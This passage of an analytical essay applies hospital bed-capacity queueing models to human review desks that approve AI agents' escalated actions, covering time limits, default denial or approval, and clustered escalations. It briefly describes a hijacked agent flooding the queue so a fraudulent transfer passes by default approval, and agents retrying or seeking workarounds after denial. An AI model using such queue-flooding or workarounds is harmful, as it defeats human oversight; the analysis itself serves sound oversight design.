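Baas and colleagues forecast one to five days ahead because a COVID-19 patient's condition could change too quickly for longer forecasts to be accurate. Even a few days' notice is useful. The planning model in *A stochastic programming approach for dynamic allocation of bed capacity* (Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) allows two days to clear a room of regular patients and open it for infectious ones. The hospital in the example has a day and a half left, so it could not open a room in time.

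The forecasts were tested on the first Dutch COVID-19 wave, up to July 2020, using only the data available on each day. The table compares their average error, measured in patients, with that of simply predicting that occupancy will equal its average over the past week.

| Hospital | Intensive care, 1 day ahead | Intensive care, 5 days ahead | Ward, 1 day ahead | Ward, 5 days ahead | Ward, 5 days ahead, using last week's average |
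|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden University Medical Centre | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| HagaZiekenhuis, The Hague | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Rijnstate, Arnhem | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Elisabeth-TweeSteden, Tilburg | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

Baas and colleagues call the forecasts very accurate, which was true one day ahead. In intensive care, they were more accurate than the weekly average at every hospital and every horizon. On the wards, this advantage had disappeared by the five-day horizon, and the weekly average did slightly better at Rijnstate and Elisabeth-TweeSteden. The forecasts were worst when the trend changed suddenly. In mid-May, for example, occupancy on the Leiden ward peaked suddenly after a decline, and the five-day forecast took five days to reflect the peak.

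The prediction intervals were a bigger problem. The 95% intervals for daily occupancy should have contained the outcome 95% of the time. They did so 90% to 99% of the time in intensive care, depending on the hospital and horizon, but only 57% to 84% of the time on the wards. Baas and colleagues considered the highest occupancy over the next three days the most valuable forecast for hospitals. On the wards, this forecast's average error was small, at 1.3 to 4.0 patients, but its 95% interval contained the outcome only 19% to 40% of the time.

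Baas and colleagues think the ward intervals were too narrow because the simulations treated the estimated admissions curve and lengths of stay as exact. Any calculation that uses only the model's Poisson variation has the same weakness. In the example, a Poisson distribution with a mean of 84 gives about a 4% chance that more than 100 patients need a bed today, but the risk is higher if the mean might be wrong. A hospital could therefore use the central forecast with some confidence, but should be wary of any stated probability of running out of ward beds.

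There is also less evidence about how the forecasts perform during rapid growth, when a shortage is most likely. Baas and colleagues describe all four test periods as the second part of the first wave. They also found that the curve-fitting was unstable with early data, when it is hard to tell where an S-shaped curve will level off. All four hospitals still used the forecasts during the second wave, and doctors in Leiden reviewed them daily.

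### Neonatal intensive care in Calgary

Changing admissions are also a problem for long-term planning. *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning Using Mt/G/∞ Queueing Models* (Akbari-Moghaddam, Down and colleagues, 2025) studied five neonatal intensive care units in Calgary from April 2016 to December 2023. It used the daily version of the sum and let both admissions and lengths of stay change over time. Assuming unlimited beds is fairly realistic here, because a critically ill newborn needs admission at once even if the unit is already strained.

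Most sites had statistically significant trends in both monthly admissions and average stays. But the trends were modest, and their effects on demand could offset each other. At the busiest site, admissions fell from 1,094 infants in 2017 to 990 in 2023, while the average stay rose from 20.7 to 23.6 days. Multiplying daily admissions by the average stay gives an offered load of about 62 beds in 2017 and 64 in 2023. Shorter swings in demand probably affected the risk of overflow more than the long-term trends did.

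Akbari-Moghaddam and colleagues compared two ways to set the number of beds. The first added a square-root buffer to long-run average occupancy. The second used the time-varying model to find the smallest number of beds that kept the daily chance of overflow below 5%.

| Site | Actual beds | Beds from the average | Resulting utilization | Beds for a 5% overflow risk | Resulting utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
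| 1 | 14 | 20 | 82% | 26 | 63% |
| 2 | 39 | 67 | 91% | 83 | 74% |
| 3 | 30 | 14 | 83% | 20 | 58% |
| 4 | 27 | 16 | 82% | 22 | 60% |
| 5 | 16 | 11 | 76% | 15 | 56% |

The first method produced an admissions-weighted average utilization of 85% across the five sites, which matches the familiar target. But at site 3, daily occupancy exceeded the planned 14 beds on more than 23% of days and was below 70% of capacity on another 32%.

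These overflow days are hypothetical, because site 3 has 30 beds, not 14. The researchers also reassigned to site 2 the infants it had transferred elsewhere because it was full, to estimate how many beds each site would need if it kept its own patients. This is why site 2 seems so short of beds and sites 3 to 5 seem to have plenty.

At 83% utilization, a 14-bed unit holds 11.6 infants on average. Even if demand never changed, ordinary Poisson variation would push the number above 14 on about 19% of days, so the 23% does not by itself show that changing demand was to blame. The plan was bad mainly because the unit was small, and planners would have seen that with a fixed-rate model too.

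When admissions vary over time, more regular stays can increase the number of beds needed, an effect that fixed-rate models miss. Akbari-Moghaddam and colleagues recalculated the number of beds as if every stay lasted the average length, and found that the sites needed 4% to 11% more beds to stay within the 5% limit. Infants who arrive together in a surge then also leave together, so their stays overlap completely. In Proudlove's approximation in the previous section, more regular stays led to shorter waits, but it assumed steady demand. A hospital with both surges and queues faces both effects, and neither model alone can show which is larger.

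There is little evidence that the Calgary model can predict future demand. Akbari-Moghaddam and colleagues used data from 2017 to 2021 to project bed requirements for 2022 and 2023, and called this a retrospective validation. But they compared the projections with their model's estimates for the whole period, not with the number of infants in the units. For site 2, the projection was 74 beds, while the estimate from the full data was 83.

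### What happens after the beds run out

An infinite-server model can estimate when demand will pass capacity and by how much, but it cannot show a hospital collapsing. It assumes that no patient waits or goes without care, and that crowding doesn't change how long patients stay. The Calgary researchers found no significant link between occupancy and time to discharge, which is consistent with the second assumption.

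The model can also badly understate a shortage once patients have to wait. Suppose that admissions in the example level off at 20 a day. With ten-day stays, the hospital's 100 beds can discharge only ten patients a day. If the other ten wait, the queue grows by ten a day, passes 100 in under two weeks and keeps growing. In the infinite-server model, demand levels off at 200 beds, so the forecast shortage never exceeds 100. The forecast is too low because the model starts every patient's stay on arrival, while a queued patient's stay doesn't start until a bed is free.

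In their 2026 paper, Baas and colleagues assume that a hospital can put excess patients in extra beds by temporarily assigning fewer nurses to each patient. They consider this assumption valid only if the expected number of extra beds per day is small, and they don't guarantee the quality of their plans if a region runs out of capacity or admissions rise very suddenly.

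## Applying the bed models to reviewers

Every part of the bed model has a counterpart at a review desk, but none of the matches is exact.

| Ward | Review desk | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | Reviewer | A bed is there all night and does not tire |
| Patient | Escalation | A written rule decides which actions become escalations |
| Length of stay | Review time | Minutes instead of days, and a reviewer can cut it short |
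| Refusal | Automatic decision, at once or at a time limit | A refused patient can try another hospital, but an expired escalation gets an answer that nobody considered |
| Overflow bed | A colleague taken off other work, or less time per case | Hurrying adds capacity without adding a person |
| Discharge | Approval or rejection | A rejected action can come straight back in another form |

### Minutes instead of days

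If the five reviewers instead spend six minutes on each case, the figure *SARC* uses, each can clear ten escalations an hour, for a total of 50. On the 20-bed ward, where stays last four days, one bed needs 40 days to serve ten patients.

Reviews are so short that a planner can usually treat each hour as a separate steady period, which isn't possible for a hospital in an epidemic. Past arrivals also matter less. In the infinite-server model with exponential service times, workload would peak at most six minutes after arrivals do, compared with ten days for hospital beds.

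The formulas assume that a free reviewer starts on a new case immediately. Green points out that the model predicts only the delay caused by unavailable servers. Any time a request sits unnoticed on a free reviewer's screen adds to the predicted delay.

### Agents on hold

Unlike a patient, whose condition can worsen while waiting for a bed, a paused agent stays paused. In *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, a deferred action stays suspended until a person decides, a timeout expires, or new information arrives.

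Some software sets no limit on how long an approval request can wait. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) compares agent harnesses, the programs that turn a language model's replies into actions. Joshi could see how five of them handled unanswered requests, and four waited indefinitely. The count comes from Joshi's memory of manual tests, with no record of versions or dates, so it is weak evidence of what most software does.

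An agent's information goes out of date while it waits for a reviewer, even if the agent itself does not deteriorate. *SARC* includes a sample specification for a purchasing agent that treats purchase-order data as stale after 60 seconds, yet allows a large order to wait ten minutes for a manager. *Faramesh* guards against this problem. After a person approves an action, the software adds the approval to its record of the current situation and evaluates the action again before deciding whether to release it.

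### Choosing how much to escalate

Agents make hundreds of tool calls a minute, according to Errico (2026) in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for checking agents' actions before they run. A tool call is a request to run a program, such as a database query. At 100 calls a minute, one agent makes 6,000 an hour, and five reviewers could check fewer than 1% of them. Somebody therefore has to set a rule for which calls to escalate, and small changes to that rule can have large effects.

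In the simulated purchasing task in *SARC*, the median order is about €4,900, and about 27 in every 1,000 orders exceed the €50,000 threshold for approval. Halving the threshold would raise this to about 88 if the distribution of orders stayed the same. Changing the threshold can therefore roughly triple the number of orders that need approval, or cut it by about two-thirds, whereas a hospital has no single setting that changes its admissions this much.

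A designer can also cap the work directly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes this for institutions that review AI output, and measures the load in review time instead of cases:

next backlog = backlog + review time admitted − capacity, or zero if that is negative

If the review time admitted in each period stays below capacity, the backlog shrinks to zero. Submissions beyond a submitter's allowance must take a separate route, which adds a cost and an identity check to each one. *Flow-by-Flow* warns that a second queue forms there if more submissions arrive than the identity checkers can handle. The cap protects reviewers from overload, but submitters who exceed their allowance wait elsewhere or give up.

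### The queue in *SARC*

*SARC*, by Gaston Besanson, is a design for controlling agents in regulated work. It treats the review desk as an M/M/c queue in which each of c reviewers clears μ cases an hour. The mean wait is then the Erlang C result:

mean wait = P(wait) ÷ (cμ − λ)

P(wait) is the probability that a new escalation has to wait, and cμ − λ is the spare capacity in cases an hour.

Besanson compares this wait with the action's "reversibility window", the time within which someone can undo the action without adding to the harm. If the mean wait is longer than the window, human review comes too late to be effective. The operator can then add reviewers, change the escalation rule, or block that type of action. In every case, the software must deny an action by default if no reviewer can handle it within the window. Besanson applies this to the human-oversight requirement in the European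 Union's AI Act. An agent that tries to place an order of €50,000 or more has to wait for a manager, and if the manager hasn't responded within 600 seconds, the software denies the order.

The useful idea here is that the escalation rule and the number of reviewers are one decision. The details need some repair, though.

First, the reversibility window applies only when people review actions after they happen, because there is nothing to undo while an action is on hold. The limit for a held action is how long the work can wait before it loses its value, which may be much shorter or longer than the reversibility window.

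Besanson's advice on changing the rule is also ambiguous. *SARC* warns that "tightening" it raises the arrival rate and lengthens the wait, then recommends tightening it when the wait is too long. Tightening could help if it means escalating the same actions earlier, since reviewers would have more time before the deadline, but escalating more actions would lengthen the wait.

Working hours also matter, but the formula leaves them out. In the sample specification, one reviewer checks new suppliers from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, and each request has a four-hour window. Outside those hours, the software holds a request only if the reviewer will return before its window closes. A request that arrives at 6 p.m. would expire eleven hours before the reviewer returns, so the software denies it, even if the reviewer had few requests that day.

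Besanson acknowledges that the claims about waiting are derived mathematically. The simulation counted about 160 escalations per 1,000 orders and assumed two reviewers at six minutes a case, which gave a utilization of about 0.42. But the published curve of waiting time against utilization is a plot of the Erlang C formula. No real reviewers took part, so *SARC* provides no evidence that a working desk follows the curve.

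The formula, too, assumes a fixed service rate, even though Besanson mentions alert fatigue elsewhere. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another model of AI escalations, assumes that human service is both constant and perfect. It leaves the effect of backlog on speed or accuracy to future work.

### Five reviewers and a ten-minute window

The Erlang C formula also gives the share of escalations that wait longer than a time t:

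P(wait longer than t) = P(wait) × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

At 45 escalations an hour, 76% have to wait, and 33% of all escalations (0.76 × e^(−5/6)) wait more than ten minutes. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Escalations an hour | Utilization | Mean wait | Share waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.60 | under 1 minute | 1% |
| 40 | 0.80 | 3 minutes | 10% |
| 45 | 0.90 | 9 minutes | 33% |
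| 49 | 0.98 | 57 minutes | 80% |

At 45 escalations an hour, the desk's mean wait is nine minutes, so it passes Besanson's test for a ten-minute window even though a third of escalations would miss that window. A better test would limit the share that misses it. To keep that share at 1%, this desk can take only about 30 escalations an hour, well below the load at which the mean looks worrying. Even the lightly loaded desk in the *SARC* simulation, with a mean wait of 1.3 minutes, would leave about 4% of escalations waiting more than ten minutes.

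The arrival rate has to include escalations from every agent that uses the desk. *SARC* defines λ per agent, which is easy to misapply when several agents share the same reviewers. Ten agents that each escalate 4.5 actions an hour produce 45 an hour in total. An eleventh brings the total to 49.5, and the mean wait rises from nine minutes to almost two hours.

By a rough calculation, a desk that starts the day with no queue and receives 49 escalations an hour would have an average wait of about 20 minutes at the end of an eight-hour shift. That is below the 57-minute average but still twice the window.

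The table counts only the time before a review starts, but the worked example in *SARC* requires a decision within ten minutes. If review times are exponential with a mean of six minutes, 19% of reviews take more than ten minutes even when they start immediately. At 40 escalations an hour, 36% of decisions would arrive late, compared with the 10% of reviews that start late. If the software denies an action while someone is still reviewing it, the reviewer's time is also wasted. The calculations below count only the time until a reviewer opens the case.

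A review team could protect urgent cases by using triage, as emergency departments do. Green describes a version of the waiting model in which servers always take the highest-priority customer next. Suppose a fifth of the 49 escalations an hour are urgent, and reviewers finish the case in hand before taking an urgent one. Urgent escalations then wait 1.4 minutes on average, and the rest wait 71 minutes. The overall average is still 57 minutes, because changing the order of service adds no capacity.

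### Adding a time limit

Erlang C sets no limit on how long someone will wait. Erlang-A adds one (the A stands for abandonment). *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers* (Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2005) applies the model to callers who hang up. The hospital equivalent is an emergency patient who leaves without seeing a doctor.

The model needs one new number, θ, the rate at which each waiting case expires. If the average time limit is ten minutes, θ is 6 an hour. When all c reviewers are busy and q cases are waiting, cases leave at a combined rate of

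cμ + qθ

A longer queue therefore loses cases faster, and at some length departures match arrivals. At 62.5 escalations an hour, a utilization of 1.25, this happens with about two cases waiting, because reviewers finish 50 cases an hour and the queue loses another 6 an hour for each case waiting, which makes 62. Under Erlang C, the queue would grow forever at this load.

Little's law gives a simple rule for the share that expires. Cases expire at a rate of θ times the average queue length, and the average queue length is λ times the mean wait. Dividing by λ gives

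share that expires = θ × mean wait

Erlang-A also links the earlier bed models. Without a time limit it becomes Erlang C, and as the limit approaches zero it becomes Erlang B. *The Number of Overlapping Customers in Erlang-A Queues* (2023) adds that Erlang-A matches the infinite-server model when the abandonment rate equals the service rate. In that case, each escalation leaves at the same rate whether or not anyone is reviewing it.

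Mandelbaum and Zeltyn compared the model with 1999 records from an Israeli bank's call center. Over 4,158 one-hour periods, the share of callers who hung up rose roughly in proportion to the average wait, as the rule predicts. The slope implied an average patience of 446 seconds. Arrivals were close to Poisson. Neither service times nor patience was exponential, but Mandelbaum and Zeltyn still judged the model useful. These records don't show how reviewers behave. A review desk is easier to model in one respect, because its operator knows the time limit exactly and doesn't have to estimate patience.

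Erlang-A treats the limit as random, however, while software usually applies the same limit to every case. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2007), in *The M/M/n+G Queue*, give exact formulas for a fixed limit D. With B as the Erlang B refusal rate and x = e^(−(cμ − λ)D), the result simplifies to

share that expires = x ÷ (1/B − 1 + (1 − ρx)/(1 − ρ))

The table applies it to the five reviewers with a ten-minute limit. In the last column, an expired case counts as a ten-minute wait.

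| Escalations an hour | Utilization | Mean wait, no limit | Share that expires | Mean wait with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 3 minutes | 2% | 2 minutes |
| 45 | 0.90 | 9 minutes | 5% | 3 minutes |
| 49 | 0.98 | 57 minutes | 8% | 4 minutes |
| 62.5 | 1.25 | grows without limit | 21% | 7 minutes |

At 49 escalations an hour, the limit removes about one case in 13 and cuts the mean wait from 57 minutes to four. Escalating 8% fewer actions would cut it only to about ten minutes. The limit cuts the wait more because it removes cases when the queue is long, when each removal shortens the wait for the most other cases. This is also why only 5% of cases expire at 45 escalations an hour, although a third would wait more than ten minutes if there were no limit.

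When reviewers are overloaded, the length of the time limit has little effect on how many cases expire. Five reviewers can decide at most 50 of the 62.5 escalations an hour, so at least a fifth must expire. Extending the limit to an hour would reduce the share from 21% to 20%, but reviewed cases would wait about 55 minutes on average. Under Erlang-A, with a random limit averaging ten minutes, 25% expire. Some cases then expire within seconds, and reviewers who could have taken them a little later are left idle.

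Over an eight-hour shift, 500 escalations arrive, and the software decides about 106 of them because they reach the ten-minute limit. Without the limit, about 100 would be waiting at the end of the shift. The overload is the same size in both cases, but the limit turns the backlog into automatic decisions. Only about seven escalations are waiting at any moment, so a manager who watches the backlog won't notice the overload.

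*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking several signs of reviewer overload, including queue age, approvals per hour and escalation rate. The gap between escalations and human decisions would show the problem here, but queue age would not. Counting expired requests directly is simpler than measuring the gap.

### Default denial and default approval

The formulas give the number of automatic decisions but not their consequences, which depend on the default. Suppose one escalated action in 20 is harmful, and harmful actions are as likely to expire as harmless ones. Of the 106 that expire in a shift, about five are harmful and 101 harmless. Default denial blocks the 101 harmless actions, and default approval lets the five harmful ones run.

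*SARC* includes an example that assigns a loss of one unit to blocking a valid action and 100 units to missing a violation. With those values, default denial loses about 101 units a shift and default approval about 530. Denial has the lower loss as long as more than about 1% of expired actions are harmful. The values are invented, but an operator could replace them with real estimates.

Most of the designs deny an action when no reviewer is available. Besanson argues that allowing it would make the escalation rule useless under load. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) also denies an unanswered request after a fixed time, and it attributes the decision to no individual, which keeps automatic denials out of the reviewers' records. Errico requires vendors to offer denial as an option when the service that checks an action is slow or unavailable.

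The two defaults also differ in how easily anyone notices the failure. Too many denials hold up work, so users complain and the operator is pressed to hire reviewers or escalate fewer actions. Too many approvals don't cause that delay, and a harmful payment may go unnoticed for weeks. The desk's miss rate wouldn't include it either, because no reviewer saw the action.

Default approval also lets an attacker get a harmful action through by flooding the queue. A person who has hijacked an agent could have it propose hundreds of harmless actions and one fraudulent transfer, then wait ten minutes for the transfer to be approved by default. If the default were denial, the same flood would stop legitimate work, but the transfer would probably not go through.

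Denying an action can also be unsafe. Errico gives the example of an agent that starts to replace a system's passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance hours. The change may be legitimate, but the software can't reliably tell, so it suspends the action. If the old passwords have leaked, an attacker can still use them after an automatic denial. An operator may therefore need a different default, or much faster review, for actions that stop harm.

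Joshi objects to automatic approval or refusal when a reviewer is available, because a timeout then decides on the reviewer's behalf. One alternative is to wait indefinitely and send a reminder. This respects the reviewer's authority, but it brings back the unlimited queue of Erlang C. In Joshi's design, if no reviewer is available, the system refuses immediately and gives that as the reason.

The wording of a refusal matters because the agent can respond to it. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" encourages the model to retry or look for a workaround. If agents resubmitted every expired action until somebody decided it, the number of undecided actions on the overloaded desk would grow by about 12.5 an hour, as it would with no time limit. *SARC* avoids this by ending the agent's run when a request times out, though the agent may make a new plan after a human denial. However, ending the run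 also stops the agent's remaining work.

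## Whether escalations arrive independently

Under the Erlang C formula, five reviewers who can together clear 50 escalations an hour can take 30 an hour with almost no waiting, but only if the escalations arrive independently. Hospital patients mostly arrive independently, but escalations from AI agents may not, and linked arrivals disrupt a review desk more than a large ward.

### Why the assumption works for patients

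If many independent sources each produce an occasional arrival, the combined stream is close to Poisson, even if no single source is. Whitt and Zhang (2016), in *A Data-Driven Model of an Emergency Department*, use this result, called the superposition theorem, to explain that emergency arrivals look Poisson because they come from the separate medical incidents of many people, each of whom rarely needs the department. There are exceptions, such as the surges that emergency staff in New York report when public transport reaches the hospital.

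The usual test relies on another property of Poisson arrivals. If the rate is constant for a few minutes, each arrival is equally likely to fall at any moment in that period. Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, tested this on an Israeli bank's call records from 1999. They divided the day into blocks, six minutes long for ordinary calls, and converted each call's position within its block into a number that should follow an exponential distribution. They applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. For 420 calls between 11:12 and 11:18 on weekday mornings, the largest gap was about three percentage points, well within what chance would produce (p ≈ 0.8).

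When Brown and colleagues pooled more than 48,000 calls, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, but the test now rejected the Poisson model (p ≈ 0.00007). With a sample that large, the test can detect deviations too small to matter to a planner, and they treated this one as very small.

In *Are Call Center and Hospital Arrivals Well Modeled by Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes?*, Kim and Whitt (2014) ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on arrivals at a bank's call center and a hospital emergency department. "Nonhomogeneous" means the arrival rate may change over time. Their first tests rejected the model, and they traced the rejections to three features of the data.

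The first was rounding. A computer that records times to the nearest second will give some arrivals identical times, which almost never happens in a true Poisson process. Brown and colleagues had dealt with this by adding a random fraction of a second to every record. The second was using blocks so long that the arrival rate changed too much within them. The third was overdispersion (an index of dispersion above 1), which appeared when Kim and Whitt combined the same hours of the same weekday from weeks with different arrival rates. Once they allowed for all three, both sets of arrivals were consistent with a Poisson process whose rate varies over time.

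### How much the daily total varies

Whitt and Zhang measured the overdispersion at Rambam Hospital in Haifa, where 23,409 patients came to the main emergency unit over 25 weeks. Daily arrivals ranged from 77 to 191 and averaged 134. How far these counts depart from a Poisson distribution depends on what a planner already knows about the day. The first row of the table is calculated from their published figures.

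| What the planner knows | Index of dispersion of daily totals |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the day | 4.2 |
| The day of the week | 1.5 |
| The day of the week and how busy that week is | 1.2 |

Most of the apparent burstiness therefore came from a weekly pattern of busy Sundays and quiet Saturdays. Whitt and Zhang suggest a model that first draws a random total for the day, then spreads that many patients randomly across the day according to the usual daily pattern. Most of their within-day tests supported the second step. They add that the remaining overdispersion is moderate enough for an ordinary Poisson model to be defensible.

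The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't detect random daily totals, because it takes the number of arrivals in each block as given and checks only how they are spread within it. If 400 linked escalations arrived evenly over one hour, a test with six-minute blocks would pass them. Checking a review log therefore also requires comparing the counts between blocks.

Predictable variation is easier to manage. *Can Customer Arrival Rates Be Modelled by Sine Waves?* found a weekly cycle and cycles of about 15, 31 and 93 days in calls to a bank in the United States. In a simulation based on those calls, a staffing plan based only on the weekly cycle kept the share of callers who waited within its 20% target. The share rose to 30% when the other cycles were set to three times their measured strength.

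Appointments can make arrivals more regular than a Poisson process. Liu, Kuhl and colleagues (2015) report an index near 0.5 for an outpatient clinic in South Korea. An operator could make escalations somewhat more regular by staggering the start times of scheduled agents, whereas starting them all at midnight would cluster the escalations.

### Why agents' escalations may be linked

The superposition theorem requires many sources that each escalate rarely, and a company with 1,000 agents may meet both conditions. The theorem also requires the sources to be independent, which is doubtful here. If the agents run on the same model with the same instructions, a document that confuses one of them will probably confuse the rest. An expired password stops every agent that uses it. A new rule that lowers a spending limit from €50,000 to €25,000 takes effect for all the agents at once.

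Even weak links matter when there are many agents. Suppose each of N agents has a probability q of escalating in a given ten minutes, and any two agents' escalations have a correlation of r. The index of dispersion across such periods is then

(1 − q) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

With 1,000 agents, q = 0.01 and r = 0.01, the index is about 11. A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to see by comparing two agents' logs, but it raises the index this much because 1,000 agents form almost half a million pairs.

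Some escalations should be much closer to independent. When developers each start their own coding agents on their own projects, the permission requests follow people's separate working days, like calls to a bank. The arrival studies above cover only patients and callers, so we can't tell from them where a given review desk falls between these cases.

### Rejected actions that return

A rejected agent may revise its action and submit it again. Erlang-R, where R stands for re-entrant, describes customers who need service several times. After each service a customer leaves for good with probability 1 − p, or returns after a delay with probability p. The offered load is

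λ ÷ ((1 − p)μ)

where λ counts only new customers and μ is the number of cases that one server can finish per hour.

Suppose agents propose 30 new actions an hour to the five reviewers, and a third of all decisions lead to another attempt. Each action then needs 1.5 reviews on average, so reviewers receive 45 escalations an hour. By the Erlang C formula, the mean wait is nine minutes, compared with under one minute without retries. If 40% of decisions led to another attempt, reviewers would receive 50 escalations an hour and have no spare capacity. But retries add little where reviewers approve nearly everything. If they rejected 5% of actions and every rejected action came back, the load would rise by only about 5%.

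Retries also raise the index of dispersion, to 2 over long periods when p is one third. But the mean wait in this model is still nine minutes, the same as for 45 independent escalations an hour. This is because an agent cannot retry until a reviewer has decided its last attempt, so retries can't all pile up in the queue at once. A high index is therefore a reason to check whether escalations are linked, but it doesn't prove that waits will be longer than Erlang C predicts.

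Yom-Tov, Sloothaak and van Leeuwaarden confirm in *The restricted Erlang-R queue* that when demand is steady, planners can usually ignore the return trips as long as they count the extra load they add. The trips matter when demand changes a lot during one customer's stay, or when the system can hold only a limited number of customers. Their example of such a limit is a server running a language model, which has memory for only so many sessions. An agent platform that caps the number of running agents would have a similar problem. Agents revising rejected actions would keep their places, so new work could have to wait even while a reviewer had nothing to do.

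### Escalations that trigger others

An escalation can also lead to others before anyone has decided it. An agent that halts halfway through updating a database may leave records that make other agents stop and ask for help. The standard model for this is the Hawkes process, named after Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in the 1970s. Early uses included earthquakes and epidemics. The arrival rate at time t is

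λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here λ₀ is a constant background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past arrivals, and h is the temporary increase in the rate that each arrival causes. The area under h is n, the average number of further arrivals that one arrival directly triggers.

Chen and Hong (2023), in *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals*, describe the process as a set of clusters. Each background arrival starts a cluster, which contains that arrival, the ones it triggers, the ones those trigger, and so on. The mean cluster size is

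1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

provided n is below 1. If n were 1 or more, the process would have no stable average rate.

The index of dispersion follows from the cluster sizes. Let K be the size of a cluster and V its variance. The number that each arrival directly triggers is Poisson with mean n, and each of those starts a smaller cluster with the same distribution as K. This gives

V = n × E[K²] = n × (V + 1/(1 − n)²)

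and therefore V = n/(1 − n)³ and E[K²] = 1/(1 − n)³. Over a long period, the number of arrivals is the total size of a Poisson number of clusters, and the variance-to-mean ratio of such a total is E[K²]/E[K]. The index is thus

(1/(1 − n)³) ÷ (1/(1 − n)) = 1/(1 − n)²

With n = 0.5, the mean cluster has two escalations and the index is 4. If escalations always came in pairs, the mean would also be two but the index would be only 2. The index is higher for Hawkes clusters because their sizes vary. 61% consist of a single escalation, and a few are large.

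The effect on waiting is greatest near full utilization. *A Robust Queueing Network Analyzer Based on Indices of Dispersion* (2020) shows that the work waiting for a single server is then proportional to the index of the arrivals plus w², where w is the standard deviation of service times divided by their mean. This resembles Proudlove's approximation for hospital beds, with the index in place of v². For exponential service times w is 1, so the sum is 2 for Poisson arrivals and 5 for Hawkes arrivals with n = 0.5. Delay is therefore 2.5 times as long with the Hawkes arrivals at the same average rate.

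| n | Mean cluster size | Index of dispersion | Delay near full utilization, compared with Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 13 times |

A similar multiple should apply to several reviewers who share one queue. At 49 escalations an hour, the mean wait for the five reviewers was 57 minutes under Erlang C, and clusters with n = 0.5 would raise it to more than two hours. At lower utilization the multiple shrinks towards 1, unless the linked escalations arrive almost simultaneously.

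Chen and Hong found in numerical experiments with a single server that ignoring self-excitation could lead to significant understaffing. The square-root rule for spare capacity also failed in these experiments, so although it works for hospital wards, it may work poorly for a review desk with strongly clustered arrivals.

An operator can estimate n from a log by reversing the formula, which gives n = 1 − 1/√(index). *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) develops an estimator of this kind from the mean and variance of counts. According to the paper, short counting periods generally make the estimate too low because they split clusters. Unrecognized changes in the background rate make it too high. The Haifa emergency unit's index of 1.5 would give n = 0.18, which would mean that about one patient in six caused another to arrive. It is much more likely that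 some days were busier than others.

The Hawkes model suits chains of events better than a common cause such as an outage. *Infinite-server queues with Hawkes input* (Koops, Saxena and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to modelling an outage by making the jump in the arrival rate random and occasionally enormous, so that most arrivals trigger almost no others but a rare one triggers a great many. For a single large event, though, simple arithmetic is more informative than either version.

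### A burst of 400

Suppose the five reviewers' desk is staffed around the clock. It can clear 50 escalations an hour and normally receives 30. One night a supplier changes its invoice format, and 400 agents escalate within a few minutes.

The reviewers can handle 20 more cases an hour than ordinarily arrive, so they need 400/20 = 20 hours to clear the burst. If they take cases in order, an ordinary escalation that arrives just after the 400 waits eight hours. About 600 ordinary escalations arrive before the queue is gone.

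Over the whole week, 5,440 escalations arrive and the desk could have handled 8,400. Utilization is therefore about 65%, which would look fine to a manager who checked nothing else. For Poisson arrivals at that utilization, Erlang C predicts a mean wait of one minute, but the actual mean is about 45 minutes. The backlog averages 200 escalations over the 20 hours, which adds 4,000 hours of waiting, or about 44 minutes per escalation, to the ordinary minute of random delay.

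Hiring is an expensive way to deal with rare bursts:

| Reviewers | Weekly utilization | Time to clear the burst |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 20 hours |
| 6 | 54% | 13 hours |
| 8 | 40% | 8 hours |
| 10 | 32% | 6 hours |

A ten-minute time limit clears the burst from the queue, but the five reviewers have started only about ten of the 400 by then. The software decides the other 390. If it approves by default, they all run unreviewed, including any that share the same mistake. If it denies by default, it stops 390 agents, perhaps in the middle of their work.

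Retries make recovery much slower. If a third of decisions lead to another attempt, the 400 escalations become 600 reviews and the normal load rises to 45 an hour, leaving capacity for only five more an hour. The burst then takes 600/5 = 120 hours, or five days, to clear, even though the same desk had a mean wait of nine minutes in steady conditions. Yom-Tov and colleagues warn about this case, in which demand changes sharply while customers are still coming back.

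### Why long stays absorb bursts

Now suppose that each of these escalations occupied a server for four days, like a patient on the 20-bed ward, instead of six minutes. With 30 arrivals an hour, 2,880 servers would be busy on average. To run at the desk's normal utilization of 60%, the system would need 4,800 servers. That would leave 1,920 free, so a burst of 400 escalations would not have to wait. At the desk, three of the five reviewers are normally busy, which leaves only two to handle the same burst.

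The arrival rate and utilization are the same in both cases, but the offered load differs. Offered load is the average number of arrivals during one average service time, so it is 2,880 when service takes four days and three when it takes six minutes. A system with long service times needs many servers, and the number free is large compared with a short burst.

Long stays also even out busy and quiet hours. Suppose arrivals double to 60 an hour for six hours and then return to 30. The desk can clear only 50 an hour, so its queue grows to 60 cases. The four-day system gains at most 180 cases, or about 6%, and still has over 1,700 free servers.

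The protection depends on the burst being short compared with a patient's stay and small compared with the hospital. The 20-bed ward has four free beds on average, so a coach crash with ten casualties would overwhelm it. An epidemic lasts longer than any one stay, so rising admissions needed their own forecasting model. A hospital that fills up also empties slowly, as happens after an epidemic's peak.

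### The San Francisco power cut

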